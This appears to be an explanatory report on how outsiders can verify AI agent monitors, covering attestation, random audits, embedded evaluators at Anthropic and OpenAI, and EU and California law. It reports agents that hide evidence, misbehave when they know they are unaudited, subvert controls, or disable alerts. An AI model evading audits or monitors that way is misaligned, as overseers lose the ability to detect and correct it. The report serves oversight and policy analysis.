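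### Proving which monitor ran

A customer may want proof that the approved monitor actually reviewed the agent's work. Some processors can provide part of this proof through attestation:

1. The two sides inspect the monitor's code and agree on a version.
2. The processor loads that code into an enclave, a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter.
3. It computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key that the chip's maker built in.
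4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed version.

AVERI, an organisation that audits AI systems, used this method to test Google's Gemini. Both organisations approved the code before AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model entered the enclave, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Google could not see the questions or AVERI the model's weights, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The technology can protect both sides' secrets, but it doesn't determine who learns the result. In this test, AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the public received no safety score.

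A live monitor would be harder to attest than a single test, because the two sides would have to approve every update. The customer also has to trust the chip's maker and whoever inspected the code. Attestation would show that the approved monitor ran, but not that it worked well or received every action. The highest grade in Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme partly addresses this by requiring the agent to run in an attested enclave too, with each tool use signed and entered in a log that others witness.

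Customers can get some assurance without special hardware. Apollo Research lets them keep approved copies of Watcher's server software and check the signature and hash before installing it. This verifies Apollo's software but not the model that answers from OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers. To detect changes in the model, a customer could save 200 harmful actions and run them through the monitor every month. If the monitor flagged 180 one month and 160 the next, the drop would probably not be due to chance. The test costs little, but it would reveal only changes that affect the kinds of action the customer had saved.

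### Random audits and surviving evidence

Auditing a random sample costs less than reviewing everything, and it might discourage agents from misbehaving when nobody is checking. Joshua Gans and Richard Holden examined this idea in an October 2026 working paper. In their model, as Market Business News describes it, a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its work. The agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and can put effort into hiding what it did.

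They conclude that infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in the model under three conditions. Evidence of the violation must survive the agent's attempts to hide it. The agent must not learn before acting whether the provider will audit that action. The provider must be able to build a strong enough penalty into the agent's objective.

A simplified version, which leaves out the agent's choice of how much to hide, shows why the evidence matters so much. Let *a* be the chance of an audit, *e* the chance that evidence survives, *L* the agent's loss if the audit finds the violation, and *g* its gain from the violation. The audits deter the agent if

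a × e × L > g

With a 5% chance of an audit and evidence that always survives, the penalty must exceed 20 times the gain from misconduct to deter it. If evidence survives only a tenth of the time, the penalty must exceed 200 times the gain, and if the agent can erase all the evidence, no penalty is large enough.

In the full model, more frequent audits deter some agents but give the others more reason to hide their violations, so a company could easily overestimate how much the extra audits helped. Suppose it audits 10% of tasks, agents commit 100 violations, and half of these leave evidence. It would find about five. If it then doubles the audits, violations fall to 40, and only one in eight leaves evidence, it would find about one. The company might think violations had fallen by 80% when they had fallen by 60%.

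*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) presents another model in which a more credible check of where evidence came from strengthens the incentive to tamper with it. Customers who audit their agents therefore need records that the agents cannot reach.

Keeping the agent from knowing when it is being audited matters even if the audit only counts violations. In *Blindfold*, Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) constructed a worst case in which the agent always knew whether it was being audited. The agent attempted violations in 79.2% of 500 simulated episodes, but the rate measured by the audits was zero. An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing which actions to examine after the agent has carried them out, if a complete record still exists.

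Gans and Holden derived their results from a theoretical model and did not test the controls in a real company. They assume that an agent weighs gains against penalties, which may be a poor description of one that deletes a database because it misunderstood a request. They also assume that the provider wants to discover violations, so their results do not cover a developer that would rather not discover them.

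A customer with an outside monitor can meet the first two conditions by keeping the records and choosing the audits in secret. The third depends largely on the developer, which trains the agent and decides what to penalize. OpenAI currently does not penalize the training samples its monitors flag.

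## Independent reviewers and the law

The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own research environment, where no customer's monitor could have observed it. An outside reviewer can inspect that environment if the developer allows it. The developer still runs its own monitor, which has access to the agents' activations and raw reasoning, and the reviewer checks how much of the agents' work the monitor covers, what it misses and what happens to its alerts.

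In September 2026 two developers promised outside reviewers unusually deep access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to host embedded evaluators, reviewers with access inside the company comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

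### Seven questions about independence

A company can call almost any outside reviewer independent. How much the word means depends on the answers to these questions:

- Who selects the reviewer?
- Who pays?
- Who decides what the review covers?
- What can the reviewer see?
- Who controls what the reviewer publishes?
- What other business do the reviewer and the developer do together?
- Who can make the developer change something?

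A reviewer's independence in one respect does not guarantee its independence in another. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, a consortium of organisations that evaluate AI. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. At a minimum, they say, no leading AI developer should own, govern or do other significant business with an evaluating organisation, and the evaluator should accept no payment that depends on its findings. They also want each developer to embed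 several organisations and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

These conditions allow the developer to pay the reviewer a flat fee, but the reviewer would still know that the developer decides on next year's contract. The reformers of Gujarat's pollution audits were stricter and had a central fund pay the auditors.

The Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for an evaluation. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to document its working conditions at OpenAI according to AEF-1. Using a standard form would let readers compare two reviews and notice that one reviewer had seen much less, though it wouldn't make a reviewer independent.

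### Accenture at Anthropic

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. The work includes attacking models to find their flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

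Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. The two companies have also launched a security product together, Cyber.AI, according to Accenture. This seems to conflict with the letter's condition on commercial ties. If Faculty published a finding that Anthropic's monitors missed a great deal, its parent company, Accenture, could lose consulting work, whatever the evaluation contract says about payment.

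Anthropic also pays for the evaluation, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Meanwhile, Anthropic is discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. Probably no qualified reviewer in a field this small is free of such ties, though having them is different from selling the company's product.

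Control over publication may be a bigger problem than payment. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an Indian Express article carrying Reuters reporting, says that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, although Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without it. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish. For new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them. Faculty, the first reviewer Anthropic let in, seems to be a new evaluator, so Anthropic may be able to block its reports.

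Accenture knows how large businesses use agents, which a small research lab may not. The deal is non-exclusive, and Anthropic expects to work with several evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. If METR and Faculty examined the same monitor and Faculty's report was much milder, readers would have reason to suspect that Faculty was too lenient.

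### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments differ, and not all of them concern monitors.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. OpenAI will give it the monitoring records for that run. If METR finds misconduct in transcripts that the monitor passed, the public could get its first outside evidence of how often the monitor misses real misconduct in training. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a broader review of the monitor itself, but not on its scope, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

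Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether models try to subvert the company's controls during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Transluce's six-week project is about OpenAI's alignment tests, so it is only indirectly relevant to agent monitors.

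Goodfire will use its tools to watch training runs from the inside and help fix the problems it finds, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This makes it closer to a supplier of monitoring than an independent reviewer. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but OpenAI did acquire Promptfoo, which provided testing to customers.

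Apollo also has business with OpenAI, whose models its monitor Watcher uses by default. A harsh report about OpenAI's monitors could endanger Apollo's access to those models, but it could also help Apollo sell its own monitor. These interests don't necessarily cancel out, and the open letter's signatories would presumably want Apollo to disclose both.

### What the assessors may see and say

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team and decides on requests for more access. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack, and OpenAI keeps a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

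Access to employees matters a great deal in a review of monitoring because they often know about a gap first. OpenAI's staff had already spotted the gap in Codex monitoring when METR and Redwood arrived in July. A reviewer who may talk only to approved employees could spend weeks looking for a problem that another engineer could explain quickly. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

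Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside reviewers. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which appears to reproduce a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, an employee who has read the news will probably hesitate before telling an outside reviewer about an unanswered alert.

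The terms for publication are better than in the July exercise, when the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut. Transluce controls its report. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but Transluce can say publicly if redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce will list the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

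Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction would be serious in a review of monitoring, because those models include the newest ones, whose agents work in OpenAI's laboratory and whose mistakes OpenAI's monitors need to catch. Transluce's complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives have not settled. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the committee can halt the release of a model, so a bad finding could have consequences, but the committee's members still belong to the organisation under review.

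Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Its criticism seems fair as a description of the terms but a little hard on the assessors, who negotiated rights to report the limits of their assessment.

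### The White House accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Signing was voluntary, and no court can enforce the accord.

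The accord may still have had an effect. OpenAI connects its four assessments to it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi points out that, in the same announcement, OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. If the company now measures itself against the accord, it has chosen the easier standard.

| Question | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI's four assessors | White House accord |
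|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| Who pays? | Anthropic | Transluce takes no payment and METR uses its own funds | Unsettled |
| Who sets the scope? | The two companies | OpenAI and each assessor by agreement | Unsettled |
| What can the reviewer see? | As much as an employee, if Anthropic keeps its promise | Selected models, records and staff | Unsettled |
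| Who controls publication? | Anthropic claims approval rights over new evaluators' reports | The assessors, within OpenAI's limits on confidential information | Unsettled |
| What other business do they share? | A joint business group and a security product | Apollo's Watcher uses OpenAI's models | Depends on the auditor |
| Who can compel a change? | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation | Nobody |
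| Does it reach agent monitoring? | Perhaps, through tests of safeguards | Yes, through METR and Apollo | Only through internal controls in general |

The last two rows matter most to people whose systems an agent might attack. Even if METR proved that a monitor does not check a tenth of the agents' work, OpenAI would not have to fix it.

### Leaks to rivals

Developers have good reason to limit access. A person who has spent four months reading OpenAI's training records would be valuable to any of its competitors. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. A list of the monitor's weaknesses would also be dangerous if it leaked.

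Apollo Research replies that a third party can examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion. For example, a reviewer could report that a monitor reviewed 89% of Codex traffic without revealing a trade secret. This approach works less well when readers need to know why a monitor failed, because the explanation may involve how the developer trains its models. One person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that companies' most valuable secrets can overlap with the information outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

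Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that an outside evaluation has to protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's, for instance by keeping the test questions from the developer. Suppose a reviewer tests a monitor by running 200 harmful transcripts on the developer's computers. If the developer's engineers can read the transcripts, they can tune the monitor to catch all 200, and next year's test will show an improvement that may not extend to anything else. Attested enclaves, like the one AVERI used with Google, could prevent this. Using new transcripts for each test could also prevent it, at greater expense.

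Having an employee observe the evaluators protects the company's secrets, but an engineer is unlikely to admit a mistake in front of a colleague from the legal department. Logging the files the evaluators open would protect much of the same information and keep their interviews with staff private. Barring evaluators from going straight to work for a competitor would also harm a review less than controlling whom they can talk to.

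### Too few reviewers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the results are hard to compare without technical standards. The Forum is the developers' industry body, so its members benefit if people conclude that outside review should develop slowly. But evaluators also complain of the shortage, and METR could spare only one researcher for OpenAI's monitoring in July.

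Limiting each evaluator to a single developer would worsen the shortage of expertise. Apollo argues that outside evaluators can pool scarce expertise and share it across several companies, but this works only if they are allowed to serve more than one. An organisation could partly solve this by using separate teams for different developers, though a group of ten people cannot form many teams.

Reviewers already use AI to make up for a shortage of people. The researchers who studied the Hugging Face agents handed much of their analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If the reviewers' agents run on the developer's models, the review may also repeat the monitor's mistakes.

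Money could help in time. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would have outside experts judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. According to the commentary, a legal requirement would create a market, which would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers.

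Checking a monitor may also require less specialized skill than checking a model. It takes a specialist to judge whether a model is hiding its intentions. But an ordinary systems auditor could get most of the figures that outsiders lack by sampling 1,000 sessions from the network logs and checking how many reached the monitor, how many alerts reached a person, and how long that person took to respond.

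### A monitor that changes every week

A review describes a monitor as it was at the time, but the developer can change the monitor's model, instructions or threshold whenever it likes. The developer can also connect the monitor to new kinds of work or disconnect it from old ones. OpenAI was already expanding its system while METR and Redwood were assessing it.

Suppose a developer changes its monitor once a week, and each change has a 2% chance of opening a serious gap that nobody closes. The chance that a monitor with no gaps at the time of the review has at least one after *n* weeks is

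1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a monitoring system has a 2% chance of developing a gap each week, the chance that at least one has opened is 8% after four weeks, 41% after half a year and 65% after a full year. The 2% is invented, and engineers do find and close gaps. But a gap in Codex's monitoring did last from May to July. Even a perfect review in April would have missed it, and readers of that review would have had no reason to worry.

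A single review can't show whether the developer behaves the same way after the reviewers leave. A developer that knows the review date can have extra staff answering alerts that week.

Outsiders have proposed several ways to keep a review current. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has argued for testing models at intervals and after significant changes to the system. METR designed its risk report on four developers to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company had just released a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit that covers a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even against deception. Because "audit" could refer to any of these levels, readers need to know which one the company bought.

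With continuing access, a reviewer could plant harmless test sessions among the agents' ordinary work and check whether the monitor reads them. If a gap lets a random tenth of sessions go unreviewed, 50 planted sessions have a 99.5% chance of revealing it, since the chance that the monitor reads all of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A reviewer could do this every week for very little money. The planted sessions must resemble real ones and cover every kind of work, because a gap that affects only training runs will not show up in tests of Codex. Because the planted sessions are harmless, they cannot show whether the monitor would recognise a harmful action.

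The reviewer could also ask for a dated record of every change to the monitor and run a fixed set of secret test cases after each important change. The tests would soon show if a new model was worse than the one it replaced. OpenAI's present agreements do not provide for this. Apollo's team leaves after four months and Transluce's after six weeks, although Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment for early 2027.

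### What the law can require

A developer that invites outside reviewers can also withdraw the invitation. A law can require the developer to give them access, or give a public authority the power to carry out its own inspections.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to this. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate the models, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and seek access to the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, the Commission can use these powers from 2 August 2026.

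The Act focuses on models, though, and an agent monitor is something the developer builds around a model. The Commission could ask about monitors as one of the ways a developer reduces risk. But the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it might not cover an unreleased model used inside a laboratory. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the Act is already sufficient to deal with AI systems that escape control, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists*. She may be right about agents in products, but the exclusion makes her claim doubtful for agents that developers use internally.

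California's SB 53 deals more directly with internal agents. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, about as much as OpenAI spends on searching its records in two days. The law does not require developers to hire outside reviewers, but they must describe how they use them.

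Two other California bills, as drafted in 2025, deal with the reviewers. Under SB 813, the attorney general would approve private bodies that certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

| Measure | Who selects the reviewer? | Who can compel a change? | Does it reach agent monitoring? |
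|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, when it appoints experts | The Commission | In products, as part of reducing risk, but doubtful before release |
| California SB 53 | The developer, if it wants one | The attorney general, through penalties | Yes, where an internal model could cause a catastrophe |
| California SB 813 (2025 draft) | The developer, from bodies the state approves | The certifying body, by withdrawing its certificate | Only if the body includes it |
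| California AB 1405 (2025 draft) | The client, from enrolled auditors | Nobody, as far as the developer is concerned | No, it regulates auditors |

Under SB 813, developers could choose the most lenient certifying body, a risk familiar from Gujarat. Public complaints under AB 1405 would help reduce that risk only if someone outside the developer could recognize a bad audit. A state measure such as Illinois's SB 315 would apply to the monitors inside laboratories only if its duties covered models before their release.

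Courts and investigators can demand evidence that invited evaluators can't. California sued OpenAI in November, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating the industry. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over internal messages, including the Slack conversations that OpenAI's assessors can't read. But such orders come after the harm, and much of the evidence may stay under seal.

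### Required incident reports

Incident reports would tell outsiders about failures that happen between reviews. More than 400 scientists have called for an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. Current rules are narrower. SB 53 requires developers to report certain critical incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an agent switches off alerts because it misreads an instruction, as one of OpenAI's did, the developer may not have to report it because the agent did not deceive anyone.

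The reporting deadline also depends on what the developer knows. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, a company should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI went public a day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. It could easily have met that deadline, and nobody outside the company would have heard about the security alert of 27 June.

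A rule designed for monitoring would start the reporting period earlier, for example when a monitor stops reviewing part of the agents' work or when nobody answers a critical alert in time. A regulator would then have learned of the Codex gap soon after OpenAI's staff found it, instead of the public learning of it on 22 October.

Such a rule could still punish the more careful company, because a developer that monitors more of its agents' work will find more incidents and look worse in any public count. Suppose each of two companies' agents commit 100 reportable acts. One company monitors 95% of the work and the other 20%, and both monitors catch 80% of the reportable acts they review. The first company reports 76 incidents and the second 16. A regulator that also received the coverage figures could correct for this by dividing each count by the share of work monitored, which gives 80 for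 both.
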